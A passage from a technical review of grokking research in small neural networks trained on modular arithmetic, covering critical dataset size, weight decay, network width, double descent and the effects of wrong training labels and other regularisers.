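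At least 6 of the 200 runs ended with clearly partial generalisation, in one case at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network, trained on 1,532 pairs, reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million and then rose to 100% as its norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues speculate that it had found a more efficient version of the rule. They also expect that many of the partial cases would have generalised fully with more training.

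The published graph of a semi-grokking run also shows sharp spikes in test accuracy. Shah told Arize AI that these were probably not real and came from a bug in the graphing code. He was referring only to the spikes, not the partial generalisation.

The threshold also depends on where training starts, which is a larger problem for the theory. A network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% accuracy, but networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If only the circuits' efficiency mattered, both should end up in the same state. The networks that started with the rule also ended with a lower training loss, so the others had not reached the best available solution. Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

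The formula from the simulation also fits the partial cases poorly. It allows a mixture only when κ is below 2, but a signal in these transformers passes through more than two layers of weights. The formula therefore illustrates the trade-off better than it describes these networks.

### Does weight decay reduce the amount of data needed?

In the theory, the critical dataset size does not depend on the weight decay strength λ, as long as λ is above zero. Yet in Power and colleagues' experiments, weight decay more than halved the amount of data the networks needed to generalize.

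However, those runs had a fixed step budget, so anything that speeds up learning lowers the amount of data needed. On Kataria's curve, halving the data makes learning about four times slower. Weight decay that made learning four times faster would therefore halve the data needed within a fixed budget, even if the critical dataset size stayed the same. The curve is steeper near the minimum amount of data, so the same speed-up reduces the data needed by less. At the steepness that Power and colleagues measured, learning ten times faster lowers the training fraction needed by only about six percentage points.

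*Exploring Grokking* repeated the comparison on addition modulo 97 with a limit of 1,800 steps and again found that weight decay helped most. The paper's run on 30% of the table needed about five times as many steps, so the comparison mostly measures speed.

The best evidence that the length of training matters comes from similar transformers learning addition modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise from 2,554 pairs in 40,000 epochs. Some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised fully from 2,050 pairs or fewer, but took millions of epochs. A minimum of 20–30% of the table is therefore the least data from which networks generalise in a practical amount of time, and the critical dataset size is much lower.

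*When Data Falls Short* goes too far in calling generalisation impossible with 25% of the data or less. Its transformers failed to generalise from 20% of the table for p = 107, about 2,290 pairs, after 30,000 iterations, both with λ = 1 and without weight decay. But with the same amount of data, a student network trained to match the probabilities that a teacher network gave to all the answers generalised quickly, even without weight decay. The teacher had already generalised with p = 113. Its probabilities give the student extra information, so the result does not measure the ordinary threshold, but it does show that 2,290 pairs can be enough for a network to represent the rule.

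The paper also reports that weight norms rose in all its experiments, and presents this as evidence against norm-based explanations. The rise is stronger evidence against the idea that the total norm must fall than against circuit efficiency, because a network can use the more efficient circuit and still have a growing norm if its confidence is also growing.

Another part of the answer is that Power and colleagues mostly compared λ = 1 with no weight decay. The theory predicts the same threshold for all positive values of λ, but makes no definite prediction for λ = 0, where weight decay no longer favours the more efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself also favours that circuit, though more weakly than weight decay does.

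The outcome also depends on how large λ is, not only on whether it is positive. Ootani trained small transformers on 80% of the inputs for addition modulo 10. The share of runs that generalised was 20% at λ = 0, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1. Slow learning could explain the failures at 0.01, but only longer runs would show whether it does. The theory does not cover the collapse at λ = 1, because it assumes that both circuits can fit the training data.

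Ungrokking is a better test of the threshold because the network starts with the rule and does not have to discover it. Its result, that the threshold barely moves with λ, supports the theory. It remains possible that λ has some effect on the threshold. The prediction assumes that both circuits become more expensive at the same rate as confidence grows. If κ differs between them, the ratio of their norms at equal strength w is

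$$\frac{P_{\text{mem}}}{P_{\text{gen}}}\;w^{\,1/\kappa_{\text{mem}}-1/\kappa_{\text{gen}}}$$

which changes with w. Since stronger weight decay lowers the strength at which training settles, it could then shift the crossover. The almost identical ungrokking curves suggest that any such shift was small over the values tested.

The main effect of weight decay is probably to reduce the amount of data a network needs to generalise within a given time. It probably has little effect on the amount below which memorising is more efficient than generalising. Papers often use the same name for both amounts. For example, *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* bases its critical size on whether its networks generalised during training, so it measures the first amount, which depends on training time.

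### Larger networks and double descent

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to networks of different sizes. They trained one-layer transformers on addition with p = 113, using 2,000 to 4,000 pairs and 11 seeds per setting. Networks of width 64 reached almost perfect test accuracy from 3,000 pairs, but those of width 32 needed 4,000.

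Huang and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size falls as networks grow. But their sweep, like the earlier ones, records accuracy at the end of training, so the result may only show that larger networks learn faster. Both figures are also several times the 500 to 1,000 pairs that Varma and colleagues estimated for networks of width 128. Averaging over seeds makes the results harder to interpret, because a mean accuracy of 50% could come from runs that all generalised halfway or from a mixture of complete successes and failures.

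The capacity to memorise rises with size. Huang and colleagues measured it by training on the whole table with random answers, giving a + b and b + a the same answer as in real addition. Combining this with the amount of data needed to generalise, they distinguish four outcomes:

| Width | Training pairs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,000 | memorises some pairs, then partly learns the rule |
| 32 | 2,600 | memorises all pairs and does not generalise |
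| 32 | 3,000 | memorises all pairs, then partly generalises |
| 64 | 3,000 | memorises all pairs, then generalises fully |

They call the second outcome ungrokking, although these networks never knew the rule and so had nothing to lose.

The smallest networks learn part of the rule for a different reason from the largest. A network of width 8 cannot store all its training examples, so once it runs out of capacity, it can reduce the training loss only by finding a pattern. Its weight norm rose as it generalised. A network of width 64 had already fitted the training data by the time it generalised, and its weight norm fell, as the efficiency theory predicts.

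This offers an explanation of double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow. With 2,600 pairs, very small networks generalised to some extent because they could not memorise everything. Networks with widths from 24 to 40 could memorise everything, and their test accuracy fell to zero. Larger networks partly generalised. With 3,000 pairs, test accuracy dipped only slightly, between widths 28 and 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 pairs it did not dip at all.

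Huang and colleagues also predicted that a harder rule would deepen the dip in test accuracy, because the generalising circuit would be less efficient. They tested this with (a + b)² modulo 113 and 3,000 pairs, and test accuracy fell to zero at width 24. This result supports the account better than the original curves do, because they changed the task to test a specific prediction.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition pairs with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction pairs that had random answers. The networks then had to be about 1,570 times larger to generalise well on addition. They argue that the random answers force a network to keep its memorising circuit, and that only a much larger network has enough spare capacity to also learn the rule. But the number of random answers made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of capacity. They reported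 the best of only three seeds for each setting, so the factor of 1,570 is very approximate.

### Which network sizes show a delay?

Efficiency concerns which circuit the network ends up using, but whether there is a visible delay also depends on how long memorising takes. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (May 2026) measured memorisation and generalisation times for two-layer transformers learning modular division from half the table. The generalisation time was the number of epochs until test accuracy reached 99%. They measured the memorisation time by training the same networks on random answers containing the same amount of information.

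They estimated that each weight can store about 0.785 bits. For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 examples of 6.85 bits each, so a network needs about 55,000 weights to memorise it. Memorisation time depended mainly on f, the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.1\,e^{11.1f}$$

With 110,000 weights, f is 0.5 and memorising takes about 3,100 epochs. With 550,000 weights, f is 0.1 and memorising takes about 37 epochs. The generalisation time is roughly proportional to the number of weights to the power −1.11, so it falls only by a factor of about six. Small networks can therefore learn the rule before they would have finished memorising, even when they have enough capacity to memorise all the training data, while larger networks memorise first and generalise after a delay.

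Grokking should then begin at the network size where the two times are equal. For ten primes from 97 to 139, Song and Ye compared this size with that of the smallest network in which all ten seeds showed a delay. The rank correlation was 0.988, although the delay typically began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. The size at which the times are equal also predicted the onset better than the prime or the storage capacity alone. The comparison isn't fully independent, because the generalisation time and the delay come from the same test accuracy curves.

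The way they measured accuracy may also hide some delays. They recorded training accuracy with dropout on and test accuracy with it off, which makes memorising look slower than it is. With random answers, turning dropout off cut the measured memorisation times by a factor of 2 to 14. So some networks with an apparent delay of zero may have memorised before they generalised.

Changing the weight decay made the prediction less reliable. Song and Ye tried seven weight decay values (λ) from 0 to 3 with each of six primes, but could locate both the crossing point and the onset in only 19 of the 42 combinations. The onset was typically 78% below the prediction at λ = 0.01 and 30% below it at λ = 1. Across these cases, knowing the crossing point gave no detectable help in predicting the onset once the prime and λ were known, so the method does not yet explain how weight decay changes the sizes that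 grok.

Extrapolating the two times to larger tables predicted that above p ≈ 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), memorising should take longer than generalising at every network size, and no size should show a delay in all seeds. Song and Ye still found five cases of a delay in all seeds at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The exact limit is uncertain, but the trend agrees with Nanda and colleagues' results for p = 401, where training on 20% of the table was already enough to remove the delay.

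## Wrong labels in the training data: when the network still finds the rule

Wrong answers in the training set usually delay grokking but often don't prevent it. A network can learn modular addition almost perfectly even when a third of its training answers are wrong. It either memorises the wrong answers alongside the rule or gives the right answers for those examples, depending mainly on weight decay. In the experiments below, the wrong answers stay fixed throughout training and all the test answers are correct.

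### The first experiment with outliers

Power and colleagues picked some training equations at random and replaced each one's answer with the answer to another training equation. They considered two possible outcomes. The network might be unable to fit these exceptions and learn only the rule, or it might fit everything with a function too complicated to generalise.

The first outcome never occurred. Every run eventually reached 100% accuracy on the training set, including the wrong answers, and the number of outliers had little effect on how long this took. Up to 1,000 outliers had little effect on generalisation, while larger numbers narrowed the range of training fractions at which the networks generalised. Half of the table for p = 97 is about 4,700 pairs, so 1,000 outliers would be a large share (21%) of a training set that size.

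### A map of the outcomes

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, varied the amount of data and the share of wrong labels together. Their two-layer network had 500 neurons (the units of its middle layer), each of which squares its input. They trained it on addition with p = 97 for 2,000 steps, using AdamW on the whole training set with a learning rate of 0.01. For each strength of weight decay, they tried 17 training fractions from 10% to 90% and 19 corruption fractions from 0% to 90%, and sorted the results by final accuracy:

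| Outcome | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | memorised |
| Partial inversion | at least 90% | below 90%, but at least 105% − ξ | some corrected |
| Full inversion | at least 90% | below 105% − ξ | nearly all corrected |
| Memorisation | below 90% | at least 90% | memorised, without the rule |
| Forgetting or confusion | below 90% | below 90% | neither rule nor labels retained |

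Here ξ is the fraction of training labels that are corrupted, and "inversion" means that test accuracy is higher than training accuracy. The thresholds don't work well when few labels are wrong. With 5% wrong labels, a network that corrects all of them has a training accuracy of 95%, so it is classified as coexistence.

The clearest comparison uses half the table with 35% wrong labels, which leaves about 3,060 right answers and 1,650 wrong ones:

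| λ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | near 100% | coexistence |
| 5 | between 70% and 90% | near 100% | partial inversion |
| 15 | about 65% | near 100% | full inversion |
| 20 | about 65%, then chance | near 100%, then chance | forgetting |

At λ = 15, the network gives the true answers to the equations whose labels are wrong. Its training accuracy of 65% is misleadingly low, because the other 35% of its answers are correct but don't match the labels.

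These values of λ are far larger than those in other experiments. With a learning rate of 0.01, λ = 15 shrinks every weight by 15% at each step, compared with 0.1% in a typical AdamW run with λ = 1. Weaker weight decay may be why Power and colleagues saw no correction of wrong labels. They also reported only that each run reached 100% training accuracy at some point, which a network can do before it starts to correct the labels.

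Across the whole grid, networks trained on more data tolerated a larger share of wrong labels. Stronger weight decay helped them generalise from less data and correct more of the wrong labels. With plenty of data, some networks corrected some of these labels even without weight decay. However, every run stopped after 2,000 steps, so the boundaries between outcomes partly reflect how quickly the networks learned.

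The pattern held for modular multiplication, and weight decay also favoured the rule over memorisation in a one-layer transformer and a three-layer ReLU network. The pattern was less robust when Doshi and colleagues replaced squared-error loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The networks then needed more regularisation and corrected wrong labels only within a narrow range of λ. Above that range, they learned nothing.

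Wang and colleagues found a similar sequence with cross-entropy loss. They trained with Adam on 80% of the table for p = 113, with 10% of the labels wrong. Without weight decay, their network fitted every label but got almost no test pairs right. At λ = 0.0001 it fitted every label and also generalised, at 0.0005 it generalised without fitting the wrong labels, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. The results of the two sweeps differ only at λ = 0, where the network trained with squared error generalised and this one did not. The different loss functions may explain this.

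### Why training accuracy drops after grokking

When Doshi and colleagues trained networks with regularisation, the networks first reached high accuracy on both the training and test data, and only later unlearned the wrong labels. Training accuracy then fell suddenly from 100% to about 100% − ξ, where ξ is the percentage of training labels that are wrong.

A simplified calculation shows why this happens after the network has learned the rule. With squared error, the network should give the labelled answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0. Suppose the rule already gives the true answer a score of 1 for every pair. To fit a wrong label exactly, the memorising part of the network must add 1 to the score of the wrong answer and subtract 1 from the score of the true one. If weight decay reduces the memorising part to a strength s, the scores become

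$$\text{wrong answer: } s \qquad\qquad \text{true answer: } 1-s$$

and the network switches to the true answer when s falls below one half. Before the network has learned the rule, no other answer competes, so the labelled answer wins at any positive s. Weight decay can therefore weaken memorisation for a long time without lowering training accuracy. If many examples have a similar s, they will cross one half at about the same time, and accuracy will drop suddenly even though the weights change smoothly.

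The scores that Doshi and colleagues recorded fit this account. For equations with wrong labels, their networks gave high scores to both the labelled answer and the true one. The labelled answer scored higher at λ = 0, the two scored about the same at λ = 5, and the true answer scored much higher at λ = 15.

Weight decay removes the memorised wrong labels rather than the rule because storing each wrong label requires larger weights, as in Varma and colleagues' theory of circuit efficiency.

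### Collapse under very strong weight decay

At λ = 20, the network learned the rule and corrected the wrong labels, but then both accuracies fell to chance as its weights shrank towards zero. This differs from the usual failure under strong weight decay, in which the network never learns.

Doshi and colleagues explain the collapse heuristically, using the gradient. Their network's output multiplies three weights together, because the middle layer squares its input. When the weights are small, halving all of them halves weight decay's pull but cuts the gradient to about a quarter. The gradient is already weak once the network has learned the rule, because little error remains to correct. They saw the collapse only in networks that had generalised, and only with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. It did not occur with ReLU or with cross-entropy.

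The collapse may happen because the optimiser's running estimate of the gradient's size adapts too slowly. Adaptive optimisers use this estimate to scale small gradients up, but under the settings used here it can fall by only about 1% per step. At λ = 20, weight decay removes 20% of every weight per step, so the gradient can shrink much faster than the estimate, which leaves the update too weak to offset the decay. This explanation still needs a direct test, for example by making the estimate adapt faster.

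### How much do wrong labels slow learning?

Singavarapu (2025), in *Investigating the impact of low to moderate level label noise*, measured how wrong labels change the timing of grokking. The study, published in the *Journal of High School Science*, is small, but it is the most detailed sweep of its kind, with five runs at each of 31 corruption fractions from 0% to 15%. Singavarapu trained a network with three hidden layers on 40% of the table for p = 97, using AdamW with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.005.

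The average time to generalise rose from 588 epochs with no wrong labels to 949 at 5%, 5,095 at 10% and 12,509 at 15%. In three sample runs, the time to reach 95% training accuracy rose only from 334 epochs with no wrong labels to 412 at 10%, so nearly all the extra time was delay between fitting the training data and generalising.

Singavarapu fitted the exponential curve

$$T \approx 412\,e^{0.235x}$$

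where x is the percentage of wrong labels. On this curve, the time doubles about every three percentage points, and each additional five points multiply it by 3.2. The measured factors are 1.6, 5.4 and 2.5. The growth is clearly steep, but it isn't steady enough to establish an exponential law.

Other details make the exact growth rate uncertain. The learning rate fell gradually during training, to just over half its peak by epoch 12,500, so the slowest runs also learned more slowly per epoch. When Singavarapu repeated the 15% wrong-label runs under the same settings, the average was 25,455 epochs instead of 12,509. The paper reports exponential growth for two of the five combinations of learning rate and weight decay it tested, and irregular behaviour or failed runs for the other three.

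The definition of success can also miss partial learning. A run counts as successful when its training accuracy has reached 95% and its test accuracy then comes within five points of that accuracy. At λ = 2 and 15% wrong labels, no run had succeeded after 50,000 epochs. But the area between the training and test accuracy curves, if it covers the rest of the run, implies an average gap of only about 14 points, compared with about 90 in the failed runs with a learning rate of 0.001. The networks with λ = 2 had probably learned much of the rule.

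Singavarapu suggests that wrong labels slow learning by giving the same equation different answers in different epochs. That cannot be the cause here, because each pair appears once in the training set and keeps the same label in every epoch. The explanation would apply if labels were redrawn at every step.

Other experiments also suggest that wrong labels delay grokking, but they don't support the exponential form. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, May 2026) found that networks grokked faster with fewer wrong labels under Adam, AdamW and Muon. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, transformers trained on 30% of the table generalised with up to 10% of their labels shuffled, but with 20% or more shuffled they did not generalise within 60,000 steps. A stronger measurement would use many seeds for each fraction of wrong labels, a constant learning rate and a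 fixed test accuracy threshold, and would include unfinished runs.

### Are wrong labels just lost data?

Wrong labels reduce the number of correct training examples. If 40% of the table is used for training and 15% of those labels are wrong, only 34% of the table has correct training labels. Having less data also slows learning, so this reduction might be the only harm the wrong labels do.

The earlier measurements of how training time depends on the amount of data allow a rough test. In the table below, the mild estimate uses Kataria's power law, and the steep one uses the 40–50% increase in training time that Power and colleagues measured for each percentage point of data removed.

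| Wrong labels | Table with right labels | Mild estimate | Steep estimate | Slowdown measured by Singavarapu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | 1.1 times | 2.0–2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 36% | 1.2 times | 3.8–5.1 times | 8.7 times |
| 15% | 34% | 1.4 times | 7.5–11 times | 21 times |

With 5% of the labels wrong, lost data could explain the whole slowdown. At 10% and 15%, the measured slowdown exceeds even the steep estimate. Allowing for the falling learning rate reduces the 15% figure only to about 17. However, both estimates come from other networks, and the true curve for this network might be steeper.

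A comparison within *Topological Signatures of Grokking* also suggests that wrong labels do more harm than simply leaving those examples out. Transformers trained on 30% of the table with a fifth of those labels shuffled, which leaves about 24% of the table correctly labelled, failed to generalise in 60,000 steps. Transformers trained on 20% of the table with no wrong labels generalised after about 35,000 to 45,000 steps for p = 197, even though they had fewer correct examples. The comparison is not exact, because the two sets of runs may have used different primes.

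The theory of early training that Wang and colleagues developed offers a reason for the additional harm. A share α of wrong labels weakens the part of the gradient that builds the rule by a factor of 1 − α. It also raises their upper bound on the variance of the random error in the gradient, which becomes proportional to

$$\frac{1-\rho+\alpha}{\rho}$$

where ρ is the training fraction. Deleting the wrong examples would lower ρ but leave the useful part at full strength. If the bound is a fair guide to the real variance, one can compare the two by dividing the square of the useful part by the variance. On this measure, training on 40% of the table with 15% wrong labels is about as bad as training on 28% with no wrong labels, rather than 34%. The calculation applies only near the start of training, so it can't predict the full delay.

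Deleting the wrong examples would show whether wrong labels delay grokking more than missing examples do. Each random split of the table and each seed would need three networks: one trained on the full training set with correct labels, one with some labels replaced by wrong ones, and one with those same examples removed. All three would use the same test set and train on their whole training set at every step, so that their step counts are comparable. Any extra time the second network took to generalize, compared with the third, would measure the delay caused by the errors themselves.

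Outside grokking, *Phases of learning dynamics in artificial neural networks* (2021) compared training on images of digits with half the labels wrong against training on only the correctly labelled images. The grid of Doshi and colleagues allows similar comparisons. For example, half the table with 30% of the labels wrong contains as many right answers as 35% of the table with none wrong. If only the number of right answers mattered, the two settings should have similar outcomes.

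### Finding the neurons that store the errors

When a network learns the rule and also memorises wrong answers, it might use different neurons for each. Doshi and colleagues tested this by measuring how periodic each neuron's weights are. The rule uses rotations round a circle, so a neuron that contributes to it should have weights that rise and fall at one frequency. A Fourier transform splits a list of weights into such frequencies. If q<sub>k</sub> is the share of the squared size of the weights in component k, the inverse participation ratio is

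$$\text{IPR} = \sum_k q_k^2$$

It equals 1 if only one component is nonzero and 1/p if all p components are equal. Each neuron's score is the average of this value over its two lists of input weights and its list of output weights.

In the network trained with 35% wrong labels and no weight decay, the neurons formed two groups, one with high periodicity scores and one with low scores. Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time. When they started with the least periodic, accuracy on the wrong labels fell, while accuracy on the test data and on the correctly labelled training data stayed high. When they started with the most periodic, test accuracy fell, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels. Together, these results are good evidence that the network relies mostly on different neurons for the rule and for the wrong labels.

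Weight decay of λ = 5 increased the share of periodic neurons, and at λ = 15 hardly any non-periodic neurons remained.

### Recovering the rule from 80% wrong labels

Liu and Lu used a much larger share of wrong labels in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*. They trained two-layer ReLU networks of different widths on half the table for p = 113, usually with AdamW and λ = 0.1, for 200,000 epochs. At 80% wrong labels, the networks' own answers to the test pairs were poor, yet their weights contained the rule.

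To extract the rule, Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and kept only that frequency in the neuron's input and output weights. The filtered network reached almost perfect test accuracy. A second network built from the removed frequencies mainly reproduced the wrong labels and generalised little. The original network had therefore learned the rule, but the memorised wrong labels outweighed it in the output.

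The filter makes every neuron periodic, but that alone does not create the rule. Each neuron also has a phase for each of its three lists of weights, which determines where the wave starts, and the neuron contributes to addition only if the two input phases add up to the output phase. The filter does not adjust the phases, and Liu and Lu found that they roughly satisfied this condition, though less closely with more wrong labels. As another check, they replaced ReLU after training with either squaring or ReLU's mirror image, which outputs only the negative part of the signal with its sign reversed. Both replacements preserved or improved test accuracy and made the network worse at reproducing wrong labels.

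The training set in the 80% experiment contains only about 1,280 right answers, along with about 5,110 wrong ones. Nanda and colleagues' transformers failed to generalise from the same number of right answers with no wrong ones, but they trained for only 40,000 epochs and without a filter, so the comparison doesn't suggest that wrong labels are useful. It is consistent with Varma and colleagues' estimate of the critical dataset size, which is below 1,280.

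The filter also worked on a transformer, though less well. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its last layer reduced accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%.

Wider networks generally handled wrong labels better. Once a network was wide enough to memorise the whole training set, extra width did not lower test accuracy and often raised it, although the gains levelled off for networks with squaring or GELU activations. With stronger weight decay, networks had to be wider before this improvement began.

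Some networks cannot memorise all the errors, whatever their width. A network that uses the same input weights for both numbers gives a + b and b + a the same output, so if the training set labels them differently, it must get at least one of the labels wrong. Liu and Lu found that test accuracy in such networks varied irregularly with width, but became regular when they corrupted the labels for both orders together. Stronger weight decay also helped, by stopping the networks from fitting the errors.

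### Why networks fit the wrong labels first

At the very start of training, networks fit the wrong labels faster than the right ones. Liu and Lu saw this with every optimiser they tried, and the difference was greater when fewer labels were wrong. This is surprising because wrong labels follow no rule, and other work had suggested that networks learn typical examples first.

Wang and colleagues explain it by counting the examples that reinforce each other early in training. Two examples do this if they have the same label and share an input number, because the network can then lower the loss on both by linking that number to that label. A correct addition table has no such pairs. If 3 + 4 is 7, no other sum beginning with 3 can be 7. A random wrong label can create such a pair, for example by giving 3 + 9 the answer 7 as well.

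For the complete table, the average number of such partners is

$$\text{wrong label: } 2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{p}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{right label: } 2\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{1}{p}\right)$$

where α is the corruption fraction. With p = 113 and 10% wrong labels, an example with a wrong label has about two partners and an example with a right label has about 0.2. The gap narrows as α rises, which matches the experiments.

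The effect occurs in roughly the first hundred epochs, so this head start can't account for the whole delay that wrong labels cause, which may last thousands of epochs. It is also weak evidence of which labels are easier to learn in the long run. The effect depends on using the whole training set at every step. Liu and Lu expect it to weaken or disappear with small batches, because an update that helps the network fit the wrong labels in one batch usually does not help it fit those in the next.

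### How separate are the rule and the errors?

Liu and Lu conclude that generalisation and memorisation are deeply entangled across neurons, while the earlier deletion experiment seems to show that they are fairly separate. Liu and Lu also ranked whole neurons, either by periodicity or by how strongly each could affect the output. Keeping only the highest-ranked neurons improved test accuracy, but much less than filtering the frequencies within every neuron did.

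Most of the conflict arises because the experiments measured different things. Doshi and colleagues pruned a network that already had almost perfect test accuracy, so deleting neurons only had to preserve that accuracy. Liu and Lu tried to improve networks that gave poor answers after training with heavy label noise. If each neuron combines one frequency that helps compute the rule with others that store errors, filtering can separate them, but deleting whole neurons can't.

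Liu and Lu also report that, in sufficiently wide networks, the neurons they selected for the rule did not overlap with those they selected for the errors. Each task can therefore rely on a different set of neurons, but the two may still be entangled, because the neurons selected for the rule may contain traces of memorised errors.

Separation was also incomplete in the pruned network. With little or no weight decay, its less periodic neurons also cancelled unwanted terms in the rule's output. Deleting these neurons affected the test loss but barely changed test accuracy, which depends only on the highest score.

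The amount of noise probably explains much of the remaining difference, since neuron selection worked better for Liu and Lu when fewer labels were wrong. But their networks also had a different loss and activation function. Applying both methods to the same networks, with 35% to 80% of the labels corrupted, would show whether the errors spread into the periodic neurons as more labels are wrong. "Deeply entangled" fairly describes the networks trained with heavy noise, but it is too strong as a general claim.

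### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout, like weight decay, can make a network ignore wrong labels. Doshi and colleagues found that it replaced memorising neurons with periodic ones in their two-layer network. They attribute this to redundancy among the periodic neurons. Addition with p = 97 has only about 48 distinct frequencies, so a network with 500 neurons can have about ten for each, and randomly switching off one of them does little harm, whereas a memorised answer has no such backup. With too much dropout, the network behaves like a much narrower one and can neither memorise all the labels nor learn the rule.

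Batch normalisation, by contrast, puts each neuron's output on a standard scale, using its average and spread over the current batch, and then multiplies it by a learned factor. In a network trained on 65% of the table with 20% wrong labels, the memorising neurons remained, but the network learned smaller factors for them than for the periodic neurons. The experiment used batches of 64 examples, and small batches helped the network correct wrong labels even without normalisation, so normalisation was not responsible for the whole effect.

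Dropout and batch normalisation were less reliable than weight decay in other networks. Dropout rates above 10% did not help the transformer. The three-layer ReLU network often failed to memorise its training set with a dropout rate of only 5%, and Doshi and colleagues do not fully understand why. With batch normalisation, the three-layer network learned the rule but still reproduced the wrong labels. Only weight decay led these larger networks to correct nearly all the wrong labels.

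### A proof for clustered data

*Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network can fit wrong labels, perform no better than chance on test data at first and still generalise later. The task is to classify points from four clusters, rather than modular addition. The clusters centred at μ<sub>1</sub> and −μ<sub>1</sub> form one class, and those centred at μ<sub>2</sub> and −μ<sub>2</sub> form the other, where μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> are perpendicular. Because each class lies on both sides of the origin, no linear classifier can do better than chance. A small constant share of the training labels is flipped.

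The network has two layers and uses ReLU. Gradient descent trains only the first layer, without weight decay. After one step, the network behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose score for a point x is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \,\langle x_i, x\rangle$$

where the n training points are x<sub>i</sub>, their labels y<sub>i</sub> are +1 or −1, and ⟨x<sub>i</sub>, x⟩ measures how far two points lie in the same direction. In a space with enough dimensions, the training points are almost perpendicular to each other. For a training point, its own term therefore dominates the sum and gives it its own label, right or wrong. A new point has no such term, and the contributions from opposite clusters largely cancel, so the network is right only about half the time.

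With more training steps, individual neurons line up with the cluster centres, and the test error becomes tiny. Xu and colleagues proved that this holds from n<sup>0.01</sup> steps, up to a constant factor, until √n steps, and that the network fits all the training labels throughout. They give no guarantee beyond that, because their proof can't rule out that the flipped labels gain too much influence.

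The assumptions are demanding because the clusters must be far enough apart to learn, but the number of dimensions must be so large that the training points are almost perpendicular. Together, these conditions require the number of dimensions to grow at least in proportion to n<sup>5.02</sup>. Even if the constant were 1, 100 training points would need more than ten billion dimensions.

These conditions make wrong labels easy to memorise, because each point has almost its own direction and fitting its label barely affects the others. In modular addition, every number appears in many training pairs, so memorising a wrong label for one pair also changes weights that other pairs use. The theorem shows that grokking can occur without weight decay even when the network has memorised wrong labels, but it doesn't establish how the delay grows with the share of wrong labels.

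## Grokking without weight decay: other regularisers, training noise and none at all

Networks can grok without weight decay. The best-known example, the division run that took almost a million steps, used none, because Power and colleagues wanted to show how late generalisation can begin. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov trained a two-layer network on 49% of the addition table modulo 97, using plain gradient descent on the squared error without momentum, small batches or any regularisation. The network still fitted its training data first and generalised much later. Its weight norms began to grow just as it started to generalise, whereas explanations based on weight decay predict that they shrink.

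Regularisation and adaptive optimisers made Gromov's networks generalise sooner and from less data. Without them, generalisation is much less certain. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, networks learning two tasks at once generalised at every positive weight decay (λ) tested but never at λ = 0. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, none of five networks trained with Adam at λ = 0 generalised within 15,000 epochs, while every network with a positive λ of up to 0.003 did. Ootani's small transformer generalised only occasionally.

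For grokking to happen, the weights must keep changing after the network gets every training example right, and whether they do depends partly on the loss function. Squared error penalises any difference between the network's scores and their targets, so it can keep changing the weights long after training accuracy reaches 100%. Gromov suggests that the network can eventually reduce this remaining error only by learning the right features.

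Under cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the right answer's lead over the others grows, so each additional unit of lead takes roughly 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that plain gradient descent would need about 10<sup>100</sup> steps to grok under cross-entropy without weight decay. Adam avoids most of this slowdown by scaling small gradients up, which is probably why the division run could succeed.

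### Training noise and flat minima

Randomness in training also keeps the weights moving. Power and colleagues tested several kinds on permutations, in runs of 100,000 steps. When they used Adam on the whole training set at every step, without weight decay or added noise, the network generalised only if it was trained on a large share of the table. Using small batches or adding noise to the updates or the weights helped, though less than weight decay did.

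The noise in the updates had a standard deviation equal to the learning rate, which is about the size of a typical Adam step. If nothing opposed it, this noise would move each weight by about 0.3 over 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Such random movement tends to enlarge the weights, so the benefit of the noise is hard to explain by a falling weight norm.

Power and colleagues conjectured that noise leads training to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Noise pushes a network out of a narrow valley in the loss more easily than out of a wide one. As a preliminary check, they trained networks from different seeds for a fixed number of steps, after which about half had generalised. They measured each network's sharpness, roughly how far the loss can rise within a small region around the final weights. Sharpness had a rank correlation of −0.795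 with test accuracy, so the networks in flatter regions had usually generalised better.

This is weak evidence for the conjecture. All the networks were trained the same way, so the check did not test whether noise causes flatness, and flatness could be a result of learning the rule. Sharpness is also an unreliable measure, as *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) points out, because it can change when the network's behaviour does not. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves every output the same but can change the sharpness greatly.

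*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) also found that a grokked network sat in a wide, flat valley, while small changes disrupted a network that had only memorised. However, the grokked network was trained with weight decay, which may have produced the flatness.

Gromov's networks grokked without any randomness after their starting weights were set, so training noise is not necessary for grokking. Noise can help a network leave a memorising solution whether or not the weight norm falls, so it is better seen as adding to the weight-norm account than replacing it.

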